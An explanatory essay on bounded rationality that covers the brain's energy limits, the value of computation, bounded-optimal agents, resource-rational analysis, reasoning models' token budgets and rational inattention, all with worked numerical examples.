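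The brain's energy budget explains its size and speed. A brain a tenth as wide would have shorter wires but only a hundredth of the surface through which to lose heat. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second. Chips switch about a billion times a second, but power rises in proportion to the switching rate. Cannell estimates that an equally efficient artificial brain would use 10 watts at the brain's speed, 10 kilowatts at a thousand times that speed and 10 megawatts at a million times. With only 10 watts, a designer can build a huge, slow memory or a small, fast one, and an animal that learns from decades of experience needs the huge one.

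Cannell limits this claim to tasks that mattered in our evolution, such as seeing. He accepts that brains are inefficient at multiplying large numbers, and he excludes methods people learn, such as ways of doing physics. So even if he is right about the brain's hardware, better ways of reasoning could still exist.

### A law or a property of wires

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* argues that these figures do not establish a physical limit. Holding a reliable bit in place may take 1 eV, but when the machine erases the bit, it can in principle recover all of that energy above kT ln 2 instead of turning it into heat. Cannell's synapses also need a lot of energy because they use noisy charge. The minimum energy for a digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers is below 0.32 eV, while his method needs about 6,000 eV.

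But the main disagreement is about wires. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, but not for moving one. The reply gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space, carrying its data any distance without using energy. Light in an optical fibre and current in a superconductor (a material with no electrical resistance) come much closer to moving data without using energy than a neuron does.

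A 1989 estimate by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle shows how much depends on this step. An axon with an insulating sheath renews its spike at gaps in the sheath, which are about a millimetre, or a million nanometres, apart. Merkle estimated that each renewal uses 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. If moving a bit requires a minimum amount of energy for every nanometre, the axon uses less than twice the Landauer limit per nanometre and is almost perfectly efficient. If the whole millimetre counts only as moving one bit, the axon uses 1.7 million times the energy needed to erase that bit.

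The energy needed per nanometre is a property of wires that work like Cannell's row of switches, losing the signal's energy at each step and replacing it. It is not a law of physics, because Landauer's formula contains a temperature but no length. Axons do lose energy all along their length, because ions flow through the membrane and the cell has to pump them back. The agreement with real chips is good evidence about present engineering, but it has a more ordinary explanation. Sending a signal down a chip's wire means charging the wire to a certain voltage, which takes energy proportional to the square of that voltage. A tenth of the voltage would take a hundredth of the energy but cause more errors.

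Cannell answered that he had always meant conventional computers, which erase bits and lose the energy. He agreed that he should say so more consistently. He also argued that the alternatives are impractical at small scales. Optical parts are too big, because the wavelength of light is about a thousand times that of an electron, and reversible computers build up errors that eventually have to be erased.

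That qualification removes much of the disagreement. Cannell may be right that nobody will soon build a 10-watt machine that greatly outperforms the brain at the brain's own tasks, but the reply is correct that physics does not forbid one. As Laughlin (2013) explains in *The influence of metabolic energy on neural computation*, the brain's own technology severely limits it because neurons can handle so little power. Such a limit applies to animals with neurons, not to every finite mind.

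### What a machine can have instead

Even if Cannell is right that no practical computer can do much better than the brain on 10 watts, a machine can use more than 10 watts.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. That is as much power as 47 million brains use. This comparison doesn't measure efficiency, because it leaves out how much useful thinking each watt produces. In *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) call the brain by far the most efficient computer we know and note that it uses less than a millionth of the power of the largest supercomputer. That difference in power doesn't measure efficiency either, because the brain and the supercomputer do different work.

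Energy efficiency matters little for many purposes. One commenter in the discussion of Cannell's claims pointed out that a machine with a person's abilities could use 1,000 times the power of a brain and still cost less than the minimum wage to run. That much power, 20 kilowatts, costs $3 an hour at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Efficiency matters much more in a robot that has to carry its own battery, so the brain's low power use is better evidence for the embodied reading than for the ceiling reading.

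*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* argues that a superhuman machine is impossible on present chips because it would need more energy than civilization can supply. Chiel and colleagues cite a similar estimate that mimicking a human brain would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year. But that estimate starts from the Blue Brain Project, which tried to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. A machine doesn't have to copy neurons in detail to do what they do, just as a chess program doesn't have to simulate a grandmaster's brain.

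A machine can also be much larger than a brain. A brain has to fit in a skull that a neck can support, while a data centre can fill several buildings and be cooled with chilled water. Electrical signals in wires travel at about half the speed of light, while the fastest axons carry signals at about 100 metres a second. In the millisecond a spike takes to travel 10 centimetres along one of these axons, a signal in a wire can travel about 150 kilometres, so a machine could be as large as a city and still have shorter signal delays than a brain.

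Faster parts also allow longer chains of reasoning in a given time. When each step depends on the result of the one before, adding neurons does not speed up the chain, because the steps cannot run at the same time. A person can recognize an object in a tenth of a second to a second, which is enough time for ten to a hundred steps at about 10 milliseconds each. A processor running at a billion cycles a second can take ten million steps in the time a neuron takes for one.

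Cannell concludes from the brain's small number of steps that no superintelligence on ordinary hardware could think much faster than an artificial brain on the same hardware. Even if this is true, that artificial brain could think much faster than a person. By his figures, one running at a thousand times the brain's speed would use 10 kilowatts. It would do a year's thinking in about nine hours, using roughly $13 of electricity at the same electricity price. Cannell estimates that it would give off about as much heat per square centimetre as a current graphics chip, which is hard to cool, but engineers already do it.

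Artificial minds could also be copied. Cannell estimated that one graphics processor of 2021 could do the calculations of a brain-sized network at roughly the brain's speed, but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold it. About 1,000 processors together would have enough memory. Because copies of the network could share one stored set of connections, the same processors could run about 1,000 copies at once, using a kilowatt or less per copy. At that rate, 946 megawatts would run nearly a million copies. All this assumes that someone knows how to make such a network think as well as a person.

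Unlike a thousand people working in parallel, the copies would not each have to learn the job first. They would be most useful on work that divides easily, such as checking a thousand possible proofs. If a tenth of a job has to happen in sequence, even a million copies cannot finish it more than ten times faster than one could. Faster hardware would also shorten the sequential part.

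## How long to think when thinking has a cost

A machine that runs fast or in many copies can do more thinking than a person, but extra thinking is worth doing only if the improvement in the decision outweighs what is lost by thinking longer. A chess player who spends ten minutes on one move has ten minutes less for the rest of the game, and a driver who thinks too long about a turn misses it.

The value of computation is the expected gain in decision quality from a further step of thought, minus the cost of that step. For a step s and possible actions a,

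VOC(s) = E[maxₐ U(a | after s)] − maxₐ U(a | now) − cost(s),

where U(a | now) is how good the agent expects action a to be, given its present beliefs. The first term is an average over everything the step might reveal. If nothing it could reveal would change the agent's choice, the step gains nothing, and its value is minus its cost. As Oh and Gobet (2025) explain in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, this makes the question of how much to think a decision problem like any other.

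### Hints at two prices

Suppose someone has to choose between two answers and can buy hints. Each hint independently favours the right answer with probability 0.7, and she goes with the majority. One hint makes her right 70% of the time. With three hints she is right if all three favour the right answer (0.7³ = 0.343) or exactly two do (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), which makes 78.4%. For any odd number n of hints, her chance of being right is

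P(n) = Σ C(n, k) 0.7ᵏ 0.3ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k hints out of n. If a right answer is worth 1, her expected net gain is P(n) minus the price of the hints.

| Hints | Chance of being right | Net gain at 0.03 a hint | Net gain at 0.003 a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 0.670 | 0.697 |
| 3 | 78.4% | **0.694** | 0.775 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 0.687 | 0.822 |
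| 11 | 92.2% | 0.592 | 0.889 |
| 21 | 97.4% | 0.344 | **0.911** |
| 31 | 99.0% | 0.060 | 0.897 |

At 0.03 a hint, she should buy three, because two more would raise her chance of being right by 0.053 but cost 0.06. At 0.003 a hint, she should buy 21, the first point at which two more would add less than they cost. A person who stops at three and a machine that stops at 21 may therefore both be thinking for the right length of time. The best number depends on the price of a hint relative to the prize for being right, so making the prize ten times larger has the same effect as making hints ten times cheaper. *Pause before action* found a similar pattern in a computer simulation of human decisions. The benefit of more time levelled off but never fell when thinking had no cost, whereas it peaked and then declined when the cost rose steadily.

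Returns also diminish. The first tenfold reduction in the cost of a hint raises accuracy by 19 percentage points, from 78.4% to 97.4%. Another, to 0.0003 a hint, makes 43 hints the best number but raises accuracy by only about 2 points, to 99.7%. The formula sets no limit at the human level, and small gains can matter a great deal when a task has many steps, so diminishing returns don't show that there is little to gain beyond that level. Someone who has to get 100 such choices right in a row has practically no chance of success at 78.4% accuracy, a 7% chance at 97.4%, and a 74% chance at 99.7%.

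The example depends on the hints being independent. If one time in ten all the hints came from the same misleading source, even a million hints would not raise accuracy above 90%. That limit comes from the evidence and holds for any mind that has no other evidence.

Judging each step separately can also lead to stopping too soon. After one hint, a second either matches it or produces a tie, so accuracy stays at 70% and the second hint is not worth taking alone. Taking a second and third hint together raises accuracy by 0.084, which is more than the 0.06 they use up at the higher cost of 0.03 per hint.

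Fixing the number of hints in advance is also wasteful. If she buys hints one at a time and stops as soon as one answer is ahead by two, she needs 3.4 hints on average and is right 84% of the time. At 0.03 a hint, her net gain is 0.741, compared with 0.694 for the best fixed number.

### The best program for a given machine

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian optimize the choice of method. Perfect rationality, which means always taking the action with the highest expected utility, is impossible in all but trivial environments because the world changes while the agent decides what to do. A chess program that searched every line to the end would pick the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and would run out of time.

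Russell and Subramanian separate the machine M from the program l that runs on it. Let V(l, M, E) be the program's expected score on that machine over a set of environments E. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run,

where "argmax" means the program with the highest score. Unlike perfect rationality, this is a standard that some program can meet, because it only asks for the best of the available programs. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. At least one of them has the best expected result in a chess tournament, although nobody knows which.

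They also give an example with deadlines. An agent has three decision procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce decisions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the agent knows that it has 7 seconds, it should run the slowest. If the deadline is instead equally likely to come at any moment in the next 10 seconds, the slowest procedure has a 30% chance of finishing in time and is worth 0.21 on average, while the middle one has a 50% chance and is worth 0.25. No combination of the three does better than the middle one alone.

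On a machine twice as fast, the slowest procedure takes 3.5 seconds and achieves the best attainable score, 0.455. The quick, shallow decision that was right for the slower machine would therefore be a mistake on this one if the deadlines stayed the same. Every embodied agent has to act in time, but the human compromise between speed and depth need not be the best one for a robot with faster parts.

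### Why a larger machine cannot have a lower optimum

Russell and Subramanian call a way of behaving feasible for a machine if some program makes the machine behave that way, with each action at the right moment. Suppose a larger machine M′ can reproduce everything the smaller machine M can do, at the same moments. Then Feasible(M) is a subset of Feasible(M′), and

max V on M′ ≥ max V on M.

The earlier point about lifting a constraint also applies to minds. At worst, the larger machine can run the smaller one's best program and leave its extra capacity idle. Shereshevskii was not a larger machine in this sense, because he could not forget trivial details. A mind that had his memory but could switch it off could do at least as well as an ordinary one.

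The timing requirement matters because larger machines can be slower. If extra memory delays every action by a tenth of a second, the larger machine can't reproduce some of the smaller one's behaviour, and its optimum may be lower.

The inequality also assumes that the extra capacity requires no resources. Suppose one machine can handle only three hints per decision and another can handle 21, and each uses a fixed number of hints. If each hint uses resources worth 0.003, the larger machine gains an extra 0.136 per decision, so it is the better choice if its added capacity requires resources worth less than that. If each hint uses resources worth 0.03, both machines do best with three hints, and the larger one is worse if its added capacity requires any resources at all. An ancestor who had to find food for a bigger brain may have been in the second position, even if a company with cheap electricity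 is in the first.

More capacity can also be a disadvantage when other agents respond to what someone is able to do as well as to what she does. In the Prisoners' Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If they play a fixed number of rounds, neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Players with unlimited reasoning ability therefore always defect. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Neyman (1985) showing that mostly cooperative play can be stable between simple machines if their number of internal states is small enough compared with the number of rounds. Two limited players can then both do better than two unlimited ones.

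This is an exception, but it concerns strategic dealings between agents. On a problem that does not react to the solver, such as proving a theorem, the inequality holds whenever the larger machine can match the smaller one's timing. The inequality does not guarantee that anyone will find the larger machine's best program.

### Who decides how long to decide

Working out how long to think also takes time. A chess player who calculated whether each line was worth examining would use up their time on those calculations, and could then ask whether the calculations were worth doing. This regress has no natural end. Russell and Subramanian point out that choosing the best sequence of computations is also often harder than solving the original problem.

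Their solution is to judge the whole program instead of each separate deliberation. A designer can choose a rule in advance, such as stopping when one answer is ahead by two, and the agent only has to follow it. Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths make a similar argument about people in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020). In their view, people have acquired good rules for most decisions through evolution, childhood development and practice, so they rarely have to work out on the spot how best to think.

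This ends the regress for the agent, but finding the rule still takes resources. Suppose finding the two-ahead rule takes resources worth as much as 100 right answers. At 0.03 a hint, the rule improves each decision by 0.047 compared with the best fixed number, so its gains make up for those resources after about 2,100 decisions. Good rules are therefore most likely for decisions that people or their ancestors made very often. We have much less reason to expect a well-tuned rule for unfamiliar problems in mathematics, which the ceiling reading is partly about. A machine can also share a rule with all its copies, which spreads the resources used to find it over more decisions.

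Lieder and Griffiths accept that adaptation has limits. A person has only partial information about the environment, and storing and choosing among separate rules for every situation would take too much memory and computation. They therefore do not expect people's rules to be perfect, even given the limits of their brains.

### Testing whether people stop at the right time

Resource rationality is the view of human thinking as the best use of limited cognitive resources. It applies bounded optimality to people. For a brain B, Lieder and Griffiths define the best rule for a single decision as

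h* = argmax (E[u(result)] − E[cost]), over all rules h that B can carry out.

The cost of thinking includes whatever the person could have achieved by using the same time and effort elsewhere. A researcher specifies the problem, assumes a set of mental operations and their costs, derives the best rule for using them, and compares its predictions with what people do. If the predictions don't match, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again. Lieder, Callaway and Griffiths (2026) wrote a book about this approach, *The Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*.

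In one much-studied experiment, people watch a cloud of moving dots and judge whether more of them are moving left or right. The picture is noisy, so a longer look gives a more reliable answer. People answer whenever they like, and then the next cloud appears, so a slow answer leaves less time for later clouds. They earn points for right answers and try to earn as many as possible per second.

The standard model of this task resembles the rule of stopping when one answer is ahead by two. The viewer keeps a running total of the evidence for one direction minus the evidence for the other, and answers when either direction is ahead by a set amount, the threshold. Bogacz and colleagues (2006) showed that this procedure reaches any given accuracy as quickly as possible, and worked out which threshold earns the most points per second.

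The hint example shows how such a threshold arises. Suppose each hint takes one second, with a 20-second pause between questions. Someone who answers after the first hint gets 120 questions right in an hour. Waiting until one answer leads by two hints raises this to 130, but waiting for a lead of three lowers it to 126, because the extra accuracy no longer makes up for answering fewer questions.

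People don't choose the best threshold at first. Lieder and Griffiths report that Holmes and Cohen (2014) found people gather too much evidence before they answer. Balci and colleagues (2011) trained people on the task over many sessions. Early on, participants favoured accuracy over points per second, but this bias shrank greatly with practice, and they came close to the best possible performance when the dots gave a clear signal.

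The remaining caution may be reasonable for someone who cannot judge time exactly. In the hint example, setting the threshold one step too high loses 4 right answers an hour, while setting it one step too low loses 10. The dot experiments are good evidence that people can learn nearly the best stopping rule for a simple, repeated task. They do not test whether a different visual system could extract the same evidence faster.

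### Costs chosen after the fact

A researcher who can revise the assumed costs after seeing the results may be able to make any behaviour look optimal. Suppose someone buys seven hints and then follows the majority of them. Seven is the best number if each hint costs between about 0.0136 and 0.0185, but five would be best at some higher price and 15 at some lower one. If the only evidence about her cost of thinking is the number of hints she buys, the claim that she chose the best number can't be tested.

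The claim becomes testable when we use the same cost to predict her behaviour in a new situation. If the prize doubles and her costs stay the same, she should buy 11 or 13 hints. If she still buys seven, the original explanation is wrong, unless someone can give an independent reason why her costs also doubled. It is better still to measure costs separately, for example by timing each mental operation before predicting how many a person will use.

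In Lieder and Griffiths's procedure, a researcher who has made reasonable attempts to model the constraints can stop and accept that people fall well short of the optimum. They say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and they describe their approach as a method for building models, not as an established fact about the mind. The framework therefore cannot serve as a premise in an argument that human thought is optimal. A particular model can support the embodied or ancestral reading only if the costs it assigns to thinking are based on evidence other than the behaviour it explains.

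### Do language models find the same problems costly?

Reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer, offer another way to study the cost of thinking. Their users pay for every token, which is a word or a piece of one. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* tested whether small changes in how options are presented, such as a preselected default, affect a model's choices. More reasoning made the strongest models less sensitive to these changes. But for GPT-5, a low level of reasoning cost nearly 30 times as much as the minimal level, and a medium level cost more than 100 times as much.

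In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda and colleagues (2025) compared the number of tokens a model used with the time people took on the same problems. MIT News reported that the problems requiring the most processing from the models also took people the longest. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) report the figures for the model DeepSeek-R1 on seven reasoning tasks. The correlation between human time and the length of the model's reasoning averaged 0.57 within tasks and was 0.97 between tasks, although the second figure is based on only seven points.

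These correlations show that the same problems tend to be hard for people and for the model, but not that either spends the right amount of thought on them. Every correlation would be the same if the model ran a thousand times faster. Similar patterns of difficulty are therefore no evidence that human reasoning is close to a general ceiling.

It is also unclear whether the extra tokens improve accuracy. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) changed the length of the reasoning that another model, gpt-oss-120b, produced, and in one condition removed it entirely. The changes had little effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. Vankov and colleagues suggest that the model learned from its training data to write longer solutions to harder problems. If so, it was using many tokens for almost no gain in accuracy,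 which is the opposite of resource rationality.

Hu and Wang defend the link between the number of tokens a model uses and the difficulty of the problem. They tested two models from the same family at three effort settings and found that token counts correlated positively with human response times in every task. In arithmetic, the harder version of a problem produced longer reasoning in 47 of 48 comparisons. People were reliably slower when an addition written in digits required carrying, but not when the same kind of problem was written in words. The larger model's reasoning length showed a similar difference, which is hard to explain by wordiness alone.

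Hu and Wang's claim that the correlations survive changes in effort is weaker. The effort setting hardly changed the length of the models' reasoning in arithmetic, and they say that an unchanged correlation is uninformative if the manipulation failed. For the same reason, the 48 comparisons are closer to 16 repeated three times. The evidence supports a link between token use and difficulty, but it doesn't show that the models use tokens efficiently.

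Training can reward efficiency directly. De Sabbata and colleagues (2024), whose method Oh and Gobet describe, trained language models with the reward

log P(right answer with the reasoning) − log P(right answer without it) − γ × (number of tokens),

where γ is the price of a token. This is the value of computation in another form. The models learned to write less on easy problems and more on hard ones.

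A model may also change its method when nothing explicitly penalizes long thinking. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) gave models a puzzle in which two of several variables determine an outcome. With few variables, the models mostly checked one pair at a time. With more, they tended to use each trial to rule out many pairs at once, except where the logic of the puzzle made this inefficient. Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality emerges from this kind of reasoning by itself. Their evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion, because the size of the puzzle and the number of trials explained only a small part of the variation in method, and the models may have learned from examples to switch methods.

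### One budget for six problems

People and machines usually have more than one problem to think about. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives a model six problems and a single budget for all of them. Three problems are easy, two are of medium difficulty and one is hard, but they are not labelled by difficulty. They come from mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning. The budget limits tokens in one version and the number of tool actions in the other. It is either 20% or 80% of what the same model uses on average without a limit.

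Wang and colleagues also ran each model on every problem separately with several different budgets. From these results they calculated how many of the six problems the model could be expected to solve with the best division of the shared budget. In 72 comparisons across six models, the models fell short of this number in 71 and matched it in one. Without tools, the average shortfall was 1.16 problems out of six.

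The best division is a demanding standard because it uses results that no model has when it starts. Wang and colleagues also compared the models with an equal split of the budget. At the larger token budget, the equal split did better for three of the six models according to the abstract, or four according to the results section. But this comparison favours the equal split, because it counts a problem as solved if any of several separate attempts both was correct and used few enough tokens.

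The effect of problem order is clearer evidence of poor allocation. Wang and colleagues shuffled the problems, so the first was on average no more valuable than the last. Yet at the smaller token budget, the models used between 21% and 53% of their output on the first of the six problems, when an equal share would have been 17%. Every model was less accurate on the sixth problem than on the first at both budgets.

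A better program sometimes recovered part of the loss on the same machine. In one test with tools and the smaller budget, Wang and colleagues required models to try every problem once before using a second action on any. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then solved 4.10 programming problems per set, up from 2.60, while the best division of the budget would have solved 4.90. But the same rule lowered another model's abstract reasoning score, with Hy-3 falling from 1.22 to 0.48. An early attempt at a programming problem gives useful feedback because the code either passes its tests or fails, while a brief attempt at an abstract puzzle may reveal little about whether more thought would help.

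## How a limit on attention produces abstraction

In the hint example, the buyer could choose how many hints to buy but not what they were about. An agent looking at the world can choose both. It can check the sky or the traffic, and it can look closely or only glance. If looking uses up a scarce resource, the agent has to decide which differences are worth noticing. An agent that decides this well treats many different things as the same.

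### Counting what an agent notices

Suppose a cyclist wakes up to one of four equally likely kinds of weather: drizzle, a downpour, cool sunshine or heat. She can find out which with two yes-or-no questions, first whether it is raining and then whether it is raining hard or whether it is hot. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so her uncertainty about the weather W is 2 bits. The general formula for uncertainty, or entropy, is

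H(W) = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w), summed over every state w.

If heat had a 70% chance and the other three had 10% each, the entropy would be only 1.36 bits, because she could usually guess correctly.

Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. Suppose a neighbour can't see the weather but can see what the cyclist is wearing, A. The mutual information is the average amount by which her clothes reduce his uncertainty:

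I(W; A) = H(W) − H(W | A).

If she always wears rain gear on wet days and light clothes on dry ones, he learns 1 bit. If she wears the same jacket every day, he learns nothing. Her clothes can depend on the weather only if she has noticed it, so the mutual information is also the minimum she must have learned about the weather before getting dressed. If she tells wet from dry correctly nine times in ten, the mutual information is 0.53 bits. Eliminating her remaining mistakes would take another 0.47 bits, almost as much.

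### Sims and the price of attention

The economist Christopher Sims brought this measure into the theory of choice. People respond slowly and somewhat erratically to economic news that anyone can look up. Economists had explained the delay by adding to their models the costs of changing prices or plans. In *Implications of rational inattention*, Sims (2003) showed that a limit on the flow of information from observations to actions could have much the same effect as those costs.

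Sims borrowed the limit from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. The capacity of a channel, such as a telephone line, is the largest possible mutual information between its input and output. Shannon proved that a channel can carry any kind of message, whether music or spreadsheets, at a rate arbitrarily close to its capacity. Sims treats a person as a channel with limited capacity, so every bit she uses on the weather is a bit she can't use on the traffic, even when the news itself is free. Rational inattention means choosing what to notice under this limit.

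This choice includes what kind of uncertainty to be left with, as well as how much. *Rational Inattention* (Sims, 2006) gives the example of someone who has to divide her wealth between spending now and later, without knowing exactly how much she has. If she knew, she would spend half now. Running out of money would be a disaster for her, but having more left than she expected would not, so she pays attention in a way that leaves her unsure how rich she might be but never lets her overspend. On average, she spends less than half.

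### Four kinds of weather

Suppose the cyclist now has three kinds of clothing. An outfit for exactly today's weather is worth 1, but choosing it takes 2 bits of information. Rain gear on a wet day, or light clothes on a dry one, is worth 0.8 and takes 1 bit. An ordinary jacket is worth 0.5 in any weather and takes no information. The wrong outfit is worth nothing. If each bit subtracts λ from the value, the three policies are worth 1 − 2λ, 0.8 − λ and 0.5.

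| Price of a bit | Exact outfit | Wet or dry outfit | Same jacket every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | **0.80** | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | **0.55** | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | **0.50** |

Sorting the weather into wet and dry beats exact matching when the penalty per bit is above 0.2, and it beats the jacket when the penalty is below 0.3. Between those values, the cyclist does best to treat drizzle and a downpour as the same, although she could tell them apart and has clothes for each.

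The range depends on the payoffs. If all the payoffs doubled, it would be 0.4 to 0.6. If the wet and dry outfits were worth only 0.7, they would never be the best choice, because the penalty per bit would have to be both above 0.3 and below 0.2. She would switch directly from exact matching to the jacket when the penalty reached 0.25.

### The general problem and its solution

The cyclist has more than three policies to choose from, since she can also glance at the sky and sometimes get it wrong. The general problem is to choose p(a|w), the probability of taking action a when the world is in state w, so as to maximize

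E[U(W, A)] − λ I(W; A),

where U(w, a) is the payoff. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, set out a general theory of decisions with a price on information. For this problem, the solution has the form

p(a|w) = p(a) × 2^(U(w, a)/λ) / Z(w).

The term p(a) is how often the agent takes action a overall, which we can think of as its habits. The next term adjusts those habits to the situation. If one action is worth λ more than another, its weight doubles relative to the other's. Z(w) makes the probabilities in state w add up to 1. When λ, the penalty on information, is close to zero, the agent nearly always takes the best action for its state. When λ is extremely large, the agent ignores the state and takes whichever action is best on average.

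The formula uses a power of two because the theory measures information in bits. Making an action twice as likely as habit makes it takes one bit, which is worthwhile only if the action is sufficiently better than the alternatives. Engineers usually write the formula with e instead of 2 and with β, the "inverse temperature", instead of 1/λ. A high β means a small penalty for each bit of information, and Ortega and colleagues call β the degree of rationality.

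The habits must be consistent with the behaviour they produce, so p(a) must equal the average of p(a|w) over all states. An agent can find them by starting with any set of habits that includes every action, working out its behaviour in each state, taking the average as its new habits, and repeating. This procedure produces categories that nobody specified in advance. The agent often takes an action that works in several states, so that action becomes more habitual and requires less attention to take again.

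Suppose each bit of information the cyclist uses subtracts 0.25 from the value of her choices, and she starts by using all seven of her outfits equally. After one round, the wet and dry outfits make up 31% of what she wears, and after about 75 rounds they make up 99%. She ends up wearing the right one of the two on 90% of days. Her choices then use only 0.54 bits and are worth 0.59 after the subtraction, compared with 0.55 if she never made a mistake.

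The best policy therefore includes some randomness. *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) points out that this is true in general of choices among separate options. Under fairly simple assumptions, it adds, the result is the logit formula, which economists already used to describe household choices. Engh (2026) credits the main results for a finite set of actions to Matějka and McKay (2015) and to Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019), and extends them to any set of choices.

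Allowing mistakes also widens the range of penalties per bit at which the wet and dry outfits are best, from 0.2–0.3 to about 0.21–0.53. But near the top of that range, their advantage almost disappears. At 0.5 per bit, glancing carelessly at the sky beats wearing the jacket every day by less than 0.01.

### How categories appear

Genewein and Braun (2013), in *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities*, used this formula to argue that abstraction comes from limited capacity, whereas the usual view was that grouping things takes extra computation. In their simplest example, an agent faces one of two equally likely tasks. Each task has its own action, which earns a reward of 1 in that task and 0 in the other. A third action earns 0.7 in both. When the penalty per bit of information is low, the agent uses the two specialized actions. As the penalty rises,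 it makes more mistakes, and at about 0.38 it abruptly switches to the third action and stops distinguishing the tasks.

Someone has to supply that all-purpose action, as someone had to supply the cyclist's rain gear. Their other example is more convincing because it includes no ready-made compromise. The agent colours squares on a three-by-three grid, and there are three tasks:

- Colour as many squares as possible while leaving one row and one column white.
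- Colour exactly four squares.
- Colour an even number of squares, with a payoff equal to the number coloured.

The best answers in the row-and-column task are nine patterns that each colour four squares. All nine are also perfect answers when the task is to colour exactly four. That second task has 126 perfect answers, but the agent ignores the other 117 even when the penalty for using information is small. By using the same nine patterns for both tasks, it loses no reward and doesn't have to tell the tasks apart, so it treats them as one category. The even-number task gives a reward of 8 for colouring eight squares, so the agent keeps it separate until the penalty becomes large. It then uses four-square patterns for every task, and this broader category lowers its reward on the even-number task.

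*Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making* (Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues, 2015) applied the formula to a shop that recommends a second product to each customer, who may have bought any of 13 products. Recommending the ideal companion, such as brush heads for an electric toothbrush, scores 3. The bestseller in the product's category scores 2.2, and the bestseller in a broader group of categories scores 1.6. As the system is able to process more information, its recommendations move from broad groups to categories to individual products, with sharp jumps between levels. The system treats toothbrushes and vacuum cleaners alike because the same recommendation works for both, regardless of how similar the products are.

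In this example too, the payoffs already contained the categories. The example shows which of the available levels of abstraction an agent should use under each limit on attention, but not how an agent would discover the category "small appliances" if it weren't already in the table.

### What an animal should see

Genewein and colleagues then penalize information processing in perception as well as in action. In their example, an animal meets others of nine sizes: three small, three medium and three large. It can hunt the small and medium ones, with special hunting methods for particular small ones, but has to flee from all the large ones. Identifying the exact size takes 3.2 bits if all nine are equally likely.

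When information is easy to process at both stages, the best perception uses only about 2 bits. It distinguishes the small animals from one another but groups the medium ones together and the large ones together. Knowing a predator's exact size would not help, because the response is always to run.

Genewein and colleagues then made the penalty for each bit of information ten times as large at the action stage and left it unchanged for perception. Using different hunting methods for small and medium prey was no longer worth the penalty, so the animal's best perception distinguished only predators from prey, which takes about 0.9 bits. A hand-designed sensor that reported size with some random error achieved about the same reward but used more information.

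They invented the payoffs for this example, and they could not prove that their procedure found the best solution. But the logic doesn't depend on the numbers. A doctor who can only prescribe rest has no reason to distinguish bacterial infections from viral ones. Once she has antibiotics, it may be worth running a laboratory test to tell them apart.

### Who has to abstract, and how much

Every finite mind has a limited capacity to process information, so it should ignore differences that never affect its actions, and often those that affect them only slightly. *The Myth of Endless Intelligence* is therefore right that seeing objects instead of quantum fields can be an advantage.

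Robots also benefit from abstraction. In *Information-Theoretic Abstractions for Planning in Agents with Computational Constraints*, Larsson, Maity and Tsiotras (2020) let a robot's limits determine how detailed its map should be. Their method merges neighbouring squares of the map when keeping them separate would reveal too little about where the obstacles are to justify the extra detail. The map becomes finer as the limits loosen. They also proved that, by their measure of route quality, the robot's route never gets worse as the map gets finer.

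The best level of detail depends on the available actions, their payoffs, and how much each bit of information subtracts from the payoff. A machine can differ from a person in all three, so the theory doesn't support the idea that the human level is best for other minds. If each bit subtracts 0.25 for the cyclist and 0.1 for a machine, she should sort the weather into wet and dry, and the machine should distinguish all four kinds. The machine would also do better, since its best policy is worth at least 0.8 and hers only 0.59. The human level of abstraction could therefore be exactly right for humans even if other minds could do much better.

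Even to claim that it is right for humans, we need separate evidence about how much effort attention takes them and how much they gain from it. Similarly, to claim that people are resource-rational, we need separate evidence about how much effort thinking takes.

### A price on bits, not on work

The theory assumes that every bit is equally hard to get, which is often false. Sims gives the example of the head of a drug company who might approve a clinical trial, commission a focus group on packaging, or step outside to see if it is raining. Each answers a yes-or-no question, and if both answers are equally likely in advance, each yields exactly one bit. He therefore limits the theory to freely available information that people fail to use because they can't process it all. It does not cover discovering things nobody knows yet.

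The theory also predicts how mistakes change with incentives. If someone has to choose between two equally likely answers, doubling the reward for a right answer should square the odds of getting it right. A person who is right two times in three, at odds of 2 to 1, should improve to odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy* reports an experiment in which people responded to incentives less than the theory predicts. The paper proposes other formulas for the effort of attention that fit better. This is good evidence that people's effort per bit of information isn't constant. It weakens the argument for abstraction less, because that argument needs only that finer distinctions take more effort, but the theory's exact values for the effort per bit at which one level of abstraction replaces another shouldn't be relied on.

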